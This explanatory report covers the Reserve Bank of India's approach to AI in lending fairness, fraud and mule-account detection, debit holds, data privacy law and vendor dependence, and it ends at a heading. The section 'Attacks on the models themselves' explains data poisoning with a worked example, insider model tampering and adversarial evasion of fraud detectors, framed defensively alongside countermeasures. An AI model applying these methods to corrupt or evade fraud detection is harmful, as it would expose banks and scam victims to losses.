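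The RBI hasn't chosen between the measures. Its June draft on model risk calls for a fairness assessment where a model might treat some customers unfairly, but that clause doesn't specify a standard. The choice of measure can also create a legal problem. A bank that finds its model too harsh on women might set them a lower cut-off, which would treat applicants differently because of their sex. The conduct rules make an exception for credit schemes for "weaker sections" of society, but it isn't clear that such a correction would count as one.

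### Testing without knowing anyone's caste

Both measures require the bank to know which group each applicant belongs to. Identity documents show sex, but ordinary loan applications usually don't include caste or religion. A bank may have good reasons to leave these out, but without them it can't check its model for bias against caste or religious groups.

Indian banks have some such records. According to Legal Wires, the RBI sets lending targets for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and religious minorities and requires tracking of lending by community in each district. But to test for fairness, a bank needs to know who applied and was refused, as well as the totals of loans made. To measure equal opportunity, it also needs an estimate of which refused applicants would have repaid, which is harder to obtain.

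A bank could check its lending model for caste bias by guessing each applicant's caste from their surname, but the guesses will often be wrong, and the errors make discrimination look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups of equal size have true approval rates of 80 and 50 per cent, and the guesses are right three times in four for each group. Each labelled group then includes people from the other, so the apparent approval rates are 72.5 and 57.5 per cent, and the measured gap is 15 points instead of 30. A bank that knows the error rate can correct for it, but one that doesn't may report that its model is nearly fair.

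Asking applicants directly would be more accurate, though many would reasonably suspect that the answer could count against them. The bank could ask a random sample after making its decisions, explain the question's purpose, and store the answers where neither loan officers nor the lending model can access them. A few thousand replies would be enough to detect a large gap in approvals, provided that rejected applicants are willing to respond.

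## Detecting fraud and protecting AI systems from attack

Malhotra's firmest claim for AI was that nothing else can keep up with fraud. Machine-learning models find patterns that fixed rules miss, especially in the accounts that receive stolen money. But most reported cybercrime losses in India come from investment scams, in which victims typically make the payments themselves. Several defences the RBI is considering against such scams need no AI. The RBI hasn't published how often its main AI tool is right.

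### Two measures of digital fraud

Banks reported 10,114 frauds in the year to March 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Bank frauds down 57% to 10,114 cases*. Only 293 were card, internet or digital payment frauds. The Home Ministry's cybercrime figure, which draws on victims' complaints, is hundreds of times larger by value. *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (Gupta, 2026) cites that figure from press reports.

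| Measure | Period | Crore rupees |
|---|---|---|
| All fraud reported by banks | Year to March 2026 | 48,021 |
| Loan fraud within that total | Year to March 2026 | 40,774 |
| Card, internet and digital payment fraud within that total | Year to March 2026 | 29 |
| Cybercrime losses, from the Home Ministry | Calendar 2025 | 22,495 |

The sharp fall in payment fraud reported by Indian banks is not evidence that AI is reducing fraud. Banks reported 28,836 cases in 2023-24 and 13,332 in 2024-25, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Large-Ticket Frauds Drive Sharp Rise in Bank Fraud Value Despite Fewer Cases*, and the count has since fallen to 293. Under July 2024 rules, banks report a payment fraud only if they conclude that someone committed it against the bank, according to a note to the Reserve Bank of India's statistics. This excludes cases in which customers send their own money to a thief.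 The RBI's series also leaves out frauds below 1 lakh rupees, while the average UPI payment is about 1,300 rupees.

Loans account for 85 per cent of the value of bank-reported fraud. Better scoring of payments would do little to stop a company from borrowing on forged financial statements.

The Home Ministry's total is a better guide to what customers lose, although it leaves out victims who never complain. Investment scams accounted for more than three-quarters of the losses it counted. Typically, the thief shows the victim a fake account with growing profits, and the victim keeps paying in.

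Neither total separates out fraud committed with AI, so nobody can tell from them how much of the problem AI has caused. This matters less for detection, because a bank that can spot a mule account can stop a payment to it whether the customer was persuaded by a cloned voice or a human fraudster.

### How a payment passes through the checks

Suppose a retired clerk who usually pays about 2,500 rupees at a time tries to send 49,000 rupees to an account she has never paid before. After she enters her PIN, her bank has perhaps a second or two to decide whether to let the payment through.

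The 50,000-rupee rule from the earlier example lets the payment pass. A learning model combines many facts, each more common in past frauds than in honest payments, instead of relying on a single threshold. The invented figures below assume that one in every 100,000 payments is fraudulent and that the facts are independent.

| Fact about the payment | How many times more common in frauds | Probability of fraud so far |
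|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.001% |
| First payment to this payee | 5 | 0.005% |
| About 20 times her usual amount | 10 | 0.05% |
| Payee opened the account three weeks ago | 8 | 0.4% |
| Twelve strangers have paid the payee since morning | 25 | 9% |

The payment then has about a one-in-eleven chance of being fraudulent. That is thousands of times the average, but the payment is probably still legitimate.

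As in lending, the real advantage of these models over fixed rules is that nobody has to work out in advance which combination of signs points to fraud. Malhotra credited the models with working in real time and learning continuously. But a computer can check a fixed rule just as fast, and continuous learning is rare in practice, since most of the AI users in the RBI's 2025 survey didn't retrain their models even periodically.

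Models also have trouble with new scams, because most of them need confirmed cases to learn from. A victim of an investment scam may take months to realise that the profits were fake, and until she complains, her payments are labelled as legitimate in the training data. A fraud analyst can write a rule against a new scam the same day she hears about it, so for the first few days the rule may well detect the scam better than the model does.

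Some models avoid this problem by looking for unusual payments instead of known kinds of fraud. But they also flag honest people who make unusual payments, such as for a wedding, and a patient thief can make the theft look normal. If the clerk sends a fake broker 2,000 rupees, gets 2,300 back and sends more each week, the broker is a familiar payee by the time she sends her savings.

A sensible bank uses both methods. If the police have confirmed that an account belongs to a money mule, the bank can block payments to it using a simple list, without estimating a probability.

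### MuleHunter

MuleHunter looks for accounts that receive money from scam victims. These accounts usually behave differently from ordinary ones, even though the victim of an investment scam may behave like any other customer. The previous governor, Shaktikanta Das, announced MuleHunter on 6 December 2024, according to the newsletter of its developer, the RBIH (2025).

The tool examines transaction patterns, money arriving from many sources, how quickly it leaves, internet addresses, devices and signs of fake identity documents, according to George's *Reserve Bank to Lock Suspicious Accounts* (2026), a report in the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi. For example, twelve people in six states might pay into a student's three-week-old account one morning. Nearly all the money leaves within ten minutes, and the phone that controls the account also controls four others. Each fact could be innocent,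 since students collect money for class trips and families share phones, but the facts are much harder to explain together.

In November 2025 Malhotra said the tool was detecting 20,000 mule accounts a month, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month*. The number of banks using it was then close to an interim target of 20, and the consulting firm EY later put the number at 26. In April 2026 M. Nagaraju, the finance ministry's top official for financial services, was still urging banks to adopt it, according to Rediff's *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (2026). Gangs can open accounts at banks that don't use the tool, so its value to the country depends partly on whether the remaining banks adopt it.

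Malhotra also said MuleHunter had "a good success rate", but he gave no rate, and it can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 20,000 accounts flagged each month belonged to mules. If 19,000 did, the tool is excellent, but if only 5,000 did, banks are wrongly suspecting 15,000 customers a month. The RBI has declined a right-to-information request for the number of accounts that the tool has identified or that banks have acted on, citing banks' competitive interests.

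A useful evaluation would also report how many mule accounts the tool missed and how much money was left in the ones it found. A mule can move stolen money out within minutes, so a bank that finds the account the next morning may recover nothing for the victims, even though the detection adds to its count and may prevent later thefts.

Other official totals are much larger. The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), part of the Home Ministry, had shared 3.29 million mule accounts from its register of suspects by June 2026, according to the press report that Gupta cites. ANI's *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026) gave a total of 27.37 lakh (2.74 million) a month later and reported that sharing them had prevented 9,518 crore rupees of fraud. The two counts may cover different dates or use different definitions. The rupee figure would overstate the benefit if it includes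 honest payments that banks stopped by mistake.

According to ANI, a study by BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, found that gangs have been switching from overseas mule accounts to Indian ones since crackdowns on scam centres in Southeast Asia. That gives Indian banks more mule accounts to find, but it also brings more of the stolen money within their reach.

A model of transactions can do little to stop a branch employee who knowingly opens accounts for a gang. In a March 2026 answer to parliament about mule accounts, the government said banks had taken disciplinary action, including dismissals, according to TaxGuru's *Misuse of Mule Accounts for Diversion of Funds* (2026).

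### The Digital Payments Intelligence Platform

The clerk's bank knows that she has never paid this payee and that the amount is unusual for her. On those facts alone, the probability of fraud is one in 2,000. Only the payee's bank knows that the account is new and that twelve strangers have paid into it. If the victims use twelve different banks, each bank sees only one odd payment.

The Digital Payments Intelligence Platform would bring such facts together. In October 2025 Malhotra said it was meant to gather information from many sources and identify risky payments before they go through, according to Moneycontrol's *RBI plans AI-driven digital payments intelligence platform to flag risky transactions*. The RBI's innovation hub was building a prototype, and a separate entity would run the finished system. In the invented example, pooling the two banks' information raises the estimate from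 one in 2,000 to one in eleven. A better model at the clerk's own bank could not do that, because the bank lacks the data. Pooling payment records also creates privacy risks.

Only the platform's simpler first phase is running, a shared "Smart Registry" that has operated since August 2025, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Annual Report* (2026). The second phase, which would use machine learning to score risk, was still in development in May 2026, and the RBI expected to finish it by March 2027. Malhotra was still calling the platform "proposed" in September 2026, and there are no results to judge yet.

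### Twenty-four million false alarms

UPI handles roughly 24 billion payments a month. If one in 100,000 were fraudulent, there would be 240,000 frauds a month. Even a detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of honest payments would flag about 24 million honest payments along with 216,000 frauds.

The chance that a flagged payment is really a fraud is:

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.9\%$$

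About 111 of every 112 alarms would be false. Even if fraud were ten times as common, about 92 per cent of them would still be false.

Reducing the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last few frauds:

| False-alarm rate | Honest payments flagged each month | Share of alarms that are frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24 million | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 2.4 million | 8% |
| 0.001% | 240,000 | 47% |

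The detection rate is fixed at 90 per cent of frauds in every row of the table. In practice, a bank that raises the threshold for an alarm also misses more frauds, unless it has better data.

People can't check this many alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing the alarms in the top row would take about 2 million hours a month, which is full-time work for more than 12,000 employees. Most of the money would also be gone before anyone reviewed the alarms.

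A bank's response to an alarm should depend on the consequences of being wrong. If the average fraud takes 10,000 rupees, a 0.9 per cent chance of fraud means an expected loss of about 90 rupees per alarm. That could easily justify a message asking the customer whether someone on the phone has told her to make the payment, but not freezing her account. Even a message can do harm, because people who see a hundred pointless warnings will probably tap through the one that matters.

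Banks have good reason to put more effort into finding mule accounts than into judging each payment, because evidence about an account builds up over time, while a payment has to go through in seconds. Even so, if one account in 1,000 belonged to a mule, a tool with the same error rates would flag roughly one honest customer for every mule.

### Slowing payments down

A delay can stop a fraud even if the bank hasn't detected it. If the clerk's 49,000 rupees stayed in her account for an hour, she might ring her daughter, who might tell her it was a scam. The Reserve Bank of India plans to explore "certain frictions" of this kind in 2026-27 to counter frauds in which customers authorise the payment themselves. It notes that these frauds continue despite extra authentication and tools that show the payee's name.

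It will also look at letting customers turn each type of digital payment on or off, and at a "kill switch" that would block all debits from an account at once. None of these measures requires a machine-learning model, so AI is probably not the only way to limit fraud. AI could still make delays more tolerable by choosing which payments to slow. Delaying every payment would make UPI impractical for everyday purchases such as vegetables, but delaying only large payments to new payees would affect far fewer people.

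Delays work best against scams that depend on panic. They would do less to protect a victim who has watched her fake profits grow for three months and is keen to invest more.

Liability rules may matter as much as technology. Under June 2026 rules for payments banks, which take deposits but don't lend, customers bear none of the loss in certain cases of bank negligence or third-party breaches that they report within five days. The rules also provide compensation for frauds with losses of up to 50,000 rupees. The RBI, the customer's bank and the bank that received the money share the cost, according to RegAlert's *Reserve Bank of India (Payments Banks* (2026). Having to pay a share gives the receiving bank a reason to look for mule accounts, which are used to take in stolen money. The RBI is also examining a wider scheme that would make the two banks jointly liable.

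### When a bank freezes an honest customer's money

Suppose a thief spends 500 stolen rupees at a tailor's shop. The tailor has done nothing wrong, but her account now contains stolen money. Holding the 500 rupees would cause her a small problem, but if her bank freezes the whole account, she can't buy cloth or pay her loan instalment, and the missed payment goes on her credit record.

On 4 August 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the RBI to set a standard procedure for such freezes, called debit holds. The RBI published a draft in September and final rules for six types of bank on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). The rules take effect on 1 July 2027, though banks can adopt them earlier.

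webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Someone at an appropriately senior level approves the hold. The RBI says that "mechanical application of hold at account level shall be avoided".
2. The bank promptly tells the customer why it has held the money, how she can get it released and whom to contact.
3. She has seven days to explain.
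4. The bank decides within seven days of receiving her explanation. It either lifts the hold or continues it and reports the case to the police.
5. If no authority tells the bank within 30 days to keep the hold, the bank lifts it on the 31st day, provided its own deeper checks have satisfied it.

Customers can also complain, and the bank has 30 days to resolve the complaint.

An honest customer who takes all seven days to explain could wait about 45 days for her money. That is shorter than the 60-day maximum in the September draft, but the new limit is less firm. Under the final rules, the hold ends only if the bank is satisfied with its checks, so a bank that remains unsure could apparently hold the money for longer. The RBI also cut the time for customers to explain from 20 days to seven, which speeds up the process for someone who reads the notice and has her papers ready. But if she doesn't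 reply, Gupta notes, the bank has to report her to the police, even if she is travelling or can't read the notice.

The final rules improved on the draft's definitions. The draft defined a suspected mule transaction as any payment of 1,000 rupees or more that a monitoring system, AI or otherwise, had flagged. With tens of millions of false alarms a month, that could have caught many honest people. The final rules apply to accounts that the bank assesses as "highly suspicious", and they state that an account with suspicious transactions doesn't necessarily qualify, according to Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026). Banks also have to reduce the risk of misidentifying genuine payments and keep records of holds for five years. If the RBI collected those records, it could calculate each bank's false-alarm rate.

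Gupta doubts that every bank can exercise this power fairly. A large bank can staff a fraud desk around the clock, while a small cooperative bank may have nobody with the skills to question a flag. Senior staff there could end up approving whatever the software recommends. In Singapore, by contrast, the decision rests with the police, who order banks to restrict the accounts of people being scammed, though the aim there is to protect victims rather than to stop mules.

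### Attacks on the models themselves

The duty to give reasons can also help fraudsters. The tailor needs to know why her bank held her money, but a gang that controls a hundred accounts can learn something about the bank's detector from each notice it receives. The bank therefore has to say enough for an honest customer to answer the suspicion without revealing exactly how the detector works.

Malhotra named data poisoning, model manipulation and adversarial inputs as ways to attack an AI system. In data poisoning, an attacker puts misleading examples into the data from which a model learns. Suppose 20 of 1,000 past payments with some feature were fraudulent, so the model treats the feature as a 2 per cent risk. If an attacker adds 9,000 harmless payments with the same feature to the training data, the apparent risk falls to 0.2 per cent. The model still runs as designed, but it underestimates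 the risk. A bank can't easily distinguish this attack from a real change in customers' habits.

The main defence is to know where the data came from, which most institutions in the RBI's 2025 survey could not trace. A bank can also limit how much any small group of accounts influences the model, and test each new version on a set of trusted cases before using it. Retraining more often helps a model keep up with criminals but also gives them more chances to influence it. The continuous learning that Malhotra praised therefore needs more protection than retraining twice a year.

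Model manipulation is a looser term that can mean tampering with the finished model, for example when an insider secretly raises the score needed to trigger an alert. The obvious protection is to limit who can change a model and to log every change.

An adversarial input is a payment or document that an attacker has shaped, without altering the model, so that the detector gives it a low score while the theft still works. A thief who sends 49,000 rupees to stay below a rule's 50,000-rupee threshold is doing a simple version of this. A learned model is harder to evade because its threshold depends on many facts, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may still find an input that gets past it.

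A fraud detector will stay effective longer if it relies on facts that are hard to disguise, even if it scores slightly worse on last year's data. A thief can easily change the amount or time of a payment, but giving a mule account years of ordinary history takes much more time and money. Banks can also combine several detectors and keep some fixed rules as a backstop, so that fooling one model isn't enough.

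### AI-assisted hacking

AI also helps criminals attack the systems around the models. It can search software for weaknesses faster than people can and write convincing messages to bank employees in any language.

Several of the RBI's defences are deliberately simple. It has required banks to move their websites to addresses ending in ".bank.in", which only banks can register. By March 2026 all public, private, small finance, payments, regional rural and local area banks had moved their corporate sites, according to the RBI, while some foreign and cooperative banks were still moving. A scammer can use AI to copy a bank's website perfectly but can't give the copy a genuine address, so the protection depends on customers checking the address. New authentication requirements from 1 April 2026 also reduce reliance on one-time passwords sent by text message, according to EY. A persuasive caller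 can talk a victim into reading these passwords aloud.

On 5 November 2026 the RBI issued a cybersecurity rulebook for payment companies that aren't banks. It covers the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, as well as card networks, payment aggregators (firms that collect online payments for merchants), issuers of prepaid wallets and some operators of cash machines. Kawale (2026), in *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities*, reported these main requirements:

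- an annual audit of each operator's systems
- the source code of every critical application that the operator buys, or an escrow arrangement for it
- a certificate from developers that their applications are free of vulnerabilities
- a report to the RBI within six hours of detecting a cyber attack or outage

The rules also bring in the outside companies that run cash-machine switches, which route withdrawal requests to customers' banks.

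Access to source code is probably the most useful of these requirements. An operator with the code can search it for weaknesses using the same kinds of AI tools as an attacker, and can keep repairing the software if the supplier fails. Escrow, in which a third party holds the code and releases it under agreed conditions, helps if the supplier fails but may not let the operator search the code before then. The certificate is less useful, because no developer can honestly guarantee that a large program has no undiscovered flaws. It may still make developers test more carefully, because they are vouching for the result.

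Reports filed within six hours can help other companies if the RBI passes on warnings quickly. A weekly summary would arrive too late when AI lets criminals use the same attack on many targets in a day.

Large and medium-sized operators had to comply immediately. Small operators have until 1 April 2028. The delay is reasonable given their budgets, but it gives attackers almost 17 months to look for the weakest among them.

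## Customer data, consent and privacy

Malhotra called compliance with India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act "the floor, not the ceiling" of what customers should expect from their bank. But most of the Act isn't in force yet. From 13 May 2027, a lender will generally need a customer's consent to use her personal data and will have to delete the data once it has served its purpose. The Act doesn't make clear whether a lender can use records from one loan application to train the model used to assess later ones.

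The three temptations Malhotra named come from the way models learn. Lenders want more data because it usually improves predictions, as payment records did for Indian merchants. They want to keep records for a long time because a model needs examples from bad years such as 2020. They also want to reuse data because a bank statement that helps assess a loan can also help train a fraud detector or decide whom to offer a credit card.

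### What the Act will require

Parliament passed *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* in August 2023, and the government is bringing it into force in three stages, according to the official text on India Code (2023).

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions and the legal basis for a regulator, the Data Protection Board |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies that give people one place to grant, review and withdraw consent |
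| 13 May 2027 | Lenders' duties, customers' rights, complaints and penalties |

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) add the practical details. If the tailor from the earlier examples applies for a loan in June 2027, the lender will have these duties:

| Duty | What the lender must do | Maximum penalty (crore rupees) |
|---|---|---|
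| Notice | List the data it wants and the purpose in plain language, in a notice she can understand by itself | 50 |
| Consent | Get her clear agreement, limited to the data necessary for that purpose, and make it about as easy to withdraw as to give | 50 |
| Accuracy | Make sure that data it uses to decide about her are complete, accurate and consistent | 50 |
| Deletion | Erase the data when she withdraws consent or the purpose is over, whichever comes first, unless a law requires it to keep them | 50 |
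| Security | Take reasonable safeguards, such as encryption, access controls, logs and backups | 250 |
| Breach reporting | Tell affected customers and the Board without delay, and send the Board details within 72 hours | 200 |

A customer can ask to read the notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. If she later disputes that she agreed, the lender has to prove that she did.

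She can also ask for a summary of her data and the names of everyone who received it, and have mistakes corrected. This should help a borrower whose lender mistook a transfer from his brother for a loan, a case that the credit bureau rules don't cover. But the Act doesn't entitle him to an explanation of the lender's decision.

These are maximum penalties, which the Board can impose only for significant breaches, but they are very large by Indian banking standards. The RBI imposed penalties of 53.78 crore rupees across 353 cases in the year to March 2025, an average of about 15 lakh rupees per case, according to Mohan (2026), in *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test*. One maximum fine for poor security would exceed four years of RBI penalties at that annual total.

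The government keeps the fines, so customers whose data leaked would receive none of the money. In May 2027 the Act also repeals an older provision that let people claim compensation from companies that were negligent with sensitive data.

The Data Protection Board may not be ready to enforce any of this. It had no chairperson or members on 14 November 2026, six months after the government invited applications, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported that the government announced that day that companies could apply to the Board to become consent managers. In October, the government issued an order clarifying data audits and consent for children and people with disabilities, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements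 in India* (2026).

Existing customers get weaker protection at first. If a customer consented before the Act's duties began, the lender has to send her a notice as soon as is reasonably practicable, but it can keep using her data until she withdraws consent. Many people will ignore the notice, so banks may rely for years on consent that customers gave by ticking a box on an old form.

### Exemptions that matter for credit

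The Act protects only individuals. A sole trader's bank statement is personal data, but a company's accounts are not.

A borrower loses much of her protection under the Act when she defaults, which in the Act's example means missing a single monthly instalment. The lender can then examine her finances, assets and debts without her consent, within the limits of other disclosure laws, but it must still keep the data secure.

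Another exemption covers preventing and detecting crime, so a bank doesn't need a scammer's consent to look for mule accounts. It also applies to honest customers' data, since a fraud detector has to examine everyone's payments. It doesn't cover using the same records to sell insurance.

The government can also exempt certain classes of company, including startups, from several duties, including giving notice, keeping data accurate and deleting it. Exempting small fintech lenders would save them money, but it would remove those protections from the first-time borrowers who use such lenders most.

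### One bank statement, from request to deletion

The Account Aggregator system already handles consent for sharing financial records. If a tailor applies for a loan from a lender other than her bank, and the lender wants a year of her bank statements, she can use the system to consent to sharing them.

1. The lender sends a request through the aggregator. It specifies the records, the period they cover, the purpose, how often the lender will fetch them and when the permission expires.
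2. The tailor reads the request in the aggregator's app, chooses which accounts to share and approves or refuses. The aggregator makes a digitally signed record of her consent.
3. Her bank checks the consent and encrypts the statement.
4. The aggregator passes the encrypted file to the lender, which decrypts it and assesses her.

To encrypt the file, the lender and the customer's bank each create a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and exchange the public keys through the aggregator. Each then combines its own private key with the other's public key, which gives both the same secret. The aggregator can't read the file because it sees only the public keys and can't feasibly work out the secret from them.

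In September Malhotra said the system's design ensured that "no single entity", including the aggregator, could see or exploit the data. That is true of the aggregator but not of the lender, which has to read the statement to use it. From then on, the customer's privacy depends on the lender's conduct.

When the permission expires or the tailor withdraws it, the lender can't fetch new statements, but it still has the copies it already received. Her consent also sets how long the lender may keep those copies. However, the aggregator can't erase them from the lender's computers, and she has no easy way to check that the lender has done so.

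A lender that wants to spot trouble before a borrower defaults needs permission to check her account data repeatedly, perhaps monthly until she repays. This gives the lender much more information than a single statement would, including any medical bills or gifts to relatives that appear in later months.

Lenders can't treat a customer's approval through an Account Aggregator as consent for everything they later do with the data. SecureDApp, which sells consent software, makes this point in a press release published by the Milwaukee Sun, *SecureDApp Unveils SecureCMS to Help Indian Banks and NBFCs Meet DPDP* (2026). The company benefits if lenders worry about this, but it is right that the customer approves sharing for one specific request. The issue matters most for non-bank lenders, which accounted for 60 per cent of Account Aggregator consents in the year to March 2025, according to the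 release.

The new consent managers will extend a similar design beyond finance, though the ministry's rules use the example of a customer telling one bank to send her statement to another. A consent manager must not be able to read the data it passes on, and it must keep a record of each consent for at least seven years.

### Is consent free if refusing means no loan?

The Act requires consent to be "free" and "unconditional", but the tailor gets no loan if she refuses to share her records. The Act seems to allow this to some extent, because a person who withdraws consent has to bear the consequences. In its example, an online shop can stop taking orders from a customer who withdraws consent, but still has to deliver what she has already paid for. By analogy, a lender could turn away someone who won't share any financial records, but would have to keep servicing a loan it had already made.

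The main limit on consent is that it covers only necessary data. In another of the Act's examples, a telemedicine app asks for a patient's contact list. Even if she agrees, her consent doesn't cover the list, because the app doesn't need it to provide medical care. By the same reasoning, the tailor's lender couldn't insist on using her data for marketing.

Necessity is harder to judge in lending, where almost any fact might help predict default. In the study of young Indian borrowers, call logs clearly improved predictions. A lender could argue that the logs are therefore necessary, but a borrower could reply that the lender managed without them. The RBI's 2025 digital lending rules settle this case by prohibiting lending apps from accessing files and call logs, according to the SecureDApp release, so lenders can no longer use the most informative data in that study.

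Lenders can reasonably defend asking about income and debts. Nobody has a right to borrow from a lender who knows nothing about their finances, and loan officers demanded papers long before AI. A lender could offer a manual assessment to anyone who prefers not to share digital records. But in the earlier example, lending to the tailor was unprofitable after a manual assessment, so she could have got a loan only by sharing her digital records.

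Privacy scholars have long objected that consent protects people poorly when they can't realistically refuse. Competition between borrowers makes this worse. Suppose applicants fall into four equal groups with default rates of 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent. If nobody shares records, the lender treats everyone as a 15 per cent risk. The safest group then shares its records to get better terms. The remaining applicants average about 18 per cent, so the 10 per cent group gains by sharing too. That raises the average of those left to 22.5 per cent, and the 20 per cent group follows. The lender can now treat anyone who refuses as a 25 per cent risk, including a safe borrower who values her privacy.

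A ban avoids this problem because no applicant can gain an advantage by sharing the prohibited data. It also prevents some useful predictions, so it is better suited to very intrusive data, such as call logs, than to bank statements.

Malhotra's comparison of fintechs to trustees implies a standard broader than consent. A trustee can't exploit a beneficiary just because she signed a form, so the standard would restrict some uses of data even when the customer has agreed to them. For lenders, it is still mostly advice. The Act calls them "data fiduciaries", but the explicit duty in the rules to act in a fiduciary capacity applies to consent managers.

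### Can a lender train a model on the tailor's statement?

The simplest approach is for the lender to ask a loan applicant separately for consent to train models on her bank statement. The lender needs the statement to assess her loan, but it can do that without training future models on it, so she should be able to refuse the training and still borrow. This also fits Malhotra's request that firms use data strictly within the consent they receive.

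Lenders may be able to avoid this because the Act exempts data processing that is necessary for research or statistics, if nobody uses the personal data "to take any decision specific to" an individual. A lender could argue that training is statistical, because the model learns general patterns from thousands of borrowers and the lender has already made its decision about the tailor. The opposing argument is that the lender trains the model to make decisions about individuals, perhaps including one on the tailor's next application.

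The second reading seems more convincing for a model that approves loans. If the exemption covered commercial training, a lender could collect data for one narrow purpose and then use it to build almost any product. A study of whether an existing model treats communities fairly would fit the exemption much better, because it need not affect anyone's application. But the Board hasn't ruled on this, and lenders will face legal risks until it does.

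Bank of Baroda executive director Beena Vaheed told Mohan that the bank has instructed its business units to build notices and consent into each customer process and to collect no more data than necessary. These instructions limit data collection but leave open whether the bank will ask customers before using their records to train AI.

The Act covers data about anyone who is identifiable, so bank statements can still fall under it after names are removed. Suppose one customer in 500 pays a particular shop on a particular day. If such payments were independent, only one customer in 125 million would match three of them by chance. Someone who knew three of the tailor's payments could probably find her in a file without names. A lender could reduce the risk by keeping only summaries, such as total sales and sales growth, which are often what the model uses.

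### What happens to the model after deletion

Suppose the tailor agrees to let the lender train a model on her records and later withdraws her consent. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so the lender can probably keep a model it has already trained, but it would have to leave her records out the next time it trains one. This is easy with a small lending model that the lender retrains from scratch, but expensive with a large language model, because the developer can't simply find and remove what the model learned from one person.

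Deletion can also make a lending model less accurate. Suppose 1,000 people borrow and 80 default. The lender can keep the defaulters' records while it pursues the debts, but 300 of the 920 people who repaid have theirs erased. Among the remaining 700 records, the default rate is 11.4 per cent instead of 8. A model trained on them would overestimate risk, and the lender would turn away some good borrowers. The lender can correct for this if it keeps an anonymous count of the deleted records.

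Other laws will delay many deletions. Banks have to keep transaction records for five years under anti-money-laundering law, and the RBI requires them to keep identity records for longer than that, with no upper limit, according to Mohan. The ministry's rules also require personal data and processing logs to be kept for at least one year so that the government can obtain them for certain purposes. These duties to store records don't give banks permission to train models on them, so a bank will need systems that keep a customer's old transactions available to investigators but not to its model developers.

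Finding every copy of customers' data may be the most expensive part of complying. Mohan reports that the data sit in databases, shared drives, emails, laptops, backups and vendors' systems. But Rishi Agrawal, who runs the compliance firm Teamlease RegTech, told him that big banks will spend the most on changing their own systems to request consent for each purpose, stop using data once consent is withdrawn and delete them on time. SBI has bought the software and hardware it needs and aimed to comply by December 2026, according to Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026).

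### The RBI's draft on data governance

On 15 July 2026 the RBI published a draft called "Guidance on Regulatory Expectations for Data Governance", according to Indian Cooperative's *RBI draft puts Co-op Banks' Data Governance under Board Oversight* (2026). The draft would apply to nearly every kind of institution the RBI regulates, including cooperative banks, non-bank lenders and credit bureaus.

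Each institution would have to set up a board-level data governance committee or give the job to an existing board committee. The committee would approve policies, oversee how staff carry them out, review material breaches and report important problems to the full board, according to ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026).

The draft also calls for banks to appoint data owners, data stewards and data custodians, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026). Usually, an owner is a senior manager responsible for a set of data, a steward checks its quality and a custodian runs the systems that store it. For the tailor's loan, the owner might be the head of small-business lending, who would decide which teams could use her statement.

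Two other proposals matter for AI. Institutions would keep a "single source of truth" for each piece of data, so that a lending model and a fraud model use the same figure for the tailor's income. They would also record the data's lineage, meaning where it came from and where it went. Most institutions lacked such records in 2025, and without them a bank can't reliably find every copy it has to delete.

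These proposals deal mainly with accuracy and control, so a bank could have a diligent committee and perfect records and still collect far more customer data than it needs. Gurjar (2026), in *RBI का नया मसौदा* for Business Standard's Hindi edition, noted that the draft came before new rules on expected credit losses, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Banks will have to estimate losses before borrowers default, which gives them another reason to keep long loan histories. The Act's duty to delete data begins six weeks after those rules take effect.

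Comments on the draft closed on 17 August. Nine days later, with the rules still in draft, Business Standard's *Banks, NBFCs to reset partnership terms with fintech firms* (2026) reported that lenders were reassessing fintech contracts because of the draft and the new privacy rules. The RBI doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December.

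## Dependence on outside vendors and shared models

Most Indian banks will buy their AI from outside suppliers, and small banks have little choice. Supplier failures have already cut Indian customers off from payments, while shared lending errors and AI-driven herding are still mostly predictions. The RBI's outsourcing rules give banks strong rights over their suppliers but exclude many of the smallest lenders and some of the products those lenders are most likely to buy.

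### Why small banks buy

Small lenders make too few loans to justify the cost of building AI, and they also lack the data to train it. A bank that makes 2,000 loans a year with a 4 per cent default rate sees only 80 defaults, too few to train a complex model well. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) noted in its FREE-AI report that large institutions have huge datasets that smaller ones lack.

A vendor with 50 such banks as clients could in principle learn from 4,000 defaults a year. But the RBI's outsourcing rules require a supplier to keep each lender's data separate, so it can't simply combine their records. Federated learning may offer a way around this. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers, which the vendor averages. The resulting model suits the average client, so it might still be a poor fit for a bank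 that lends mainly to fishermen.

Deputy Governor Swaminathan made the economic case for outsourcing in a November column, *Making outsourcing work* (Business Standard, 2026). A supplier can spread the cost of security, backup systems and skilled staff across many clients, so a small bank may get better protection than it could afford on its own.

Malhotra expected very few Indian banks, even large ones, to build foundation models. But a large bank can build its own lending model and use a purchased foundation model for narrower jobs, such as reading documents, while a small bank is more likely to buy a complete system.

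### From the bank to the cloud

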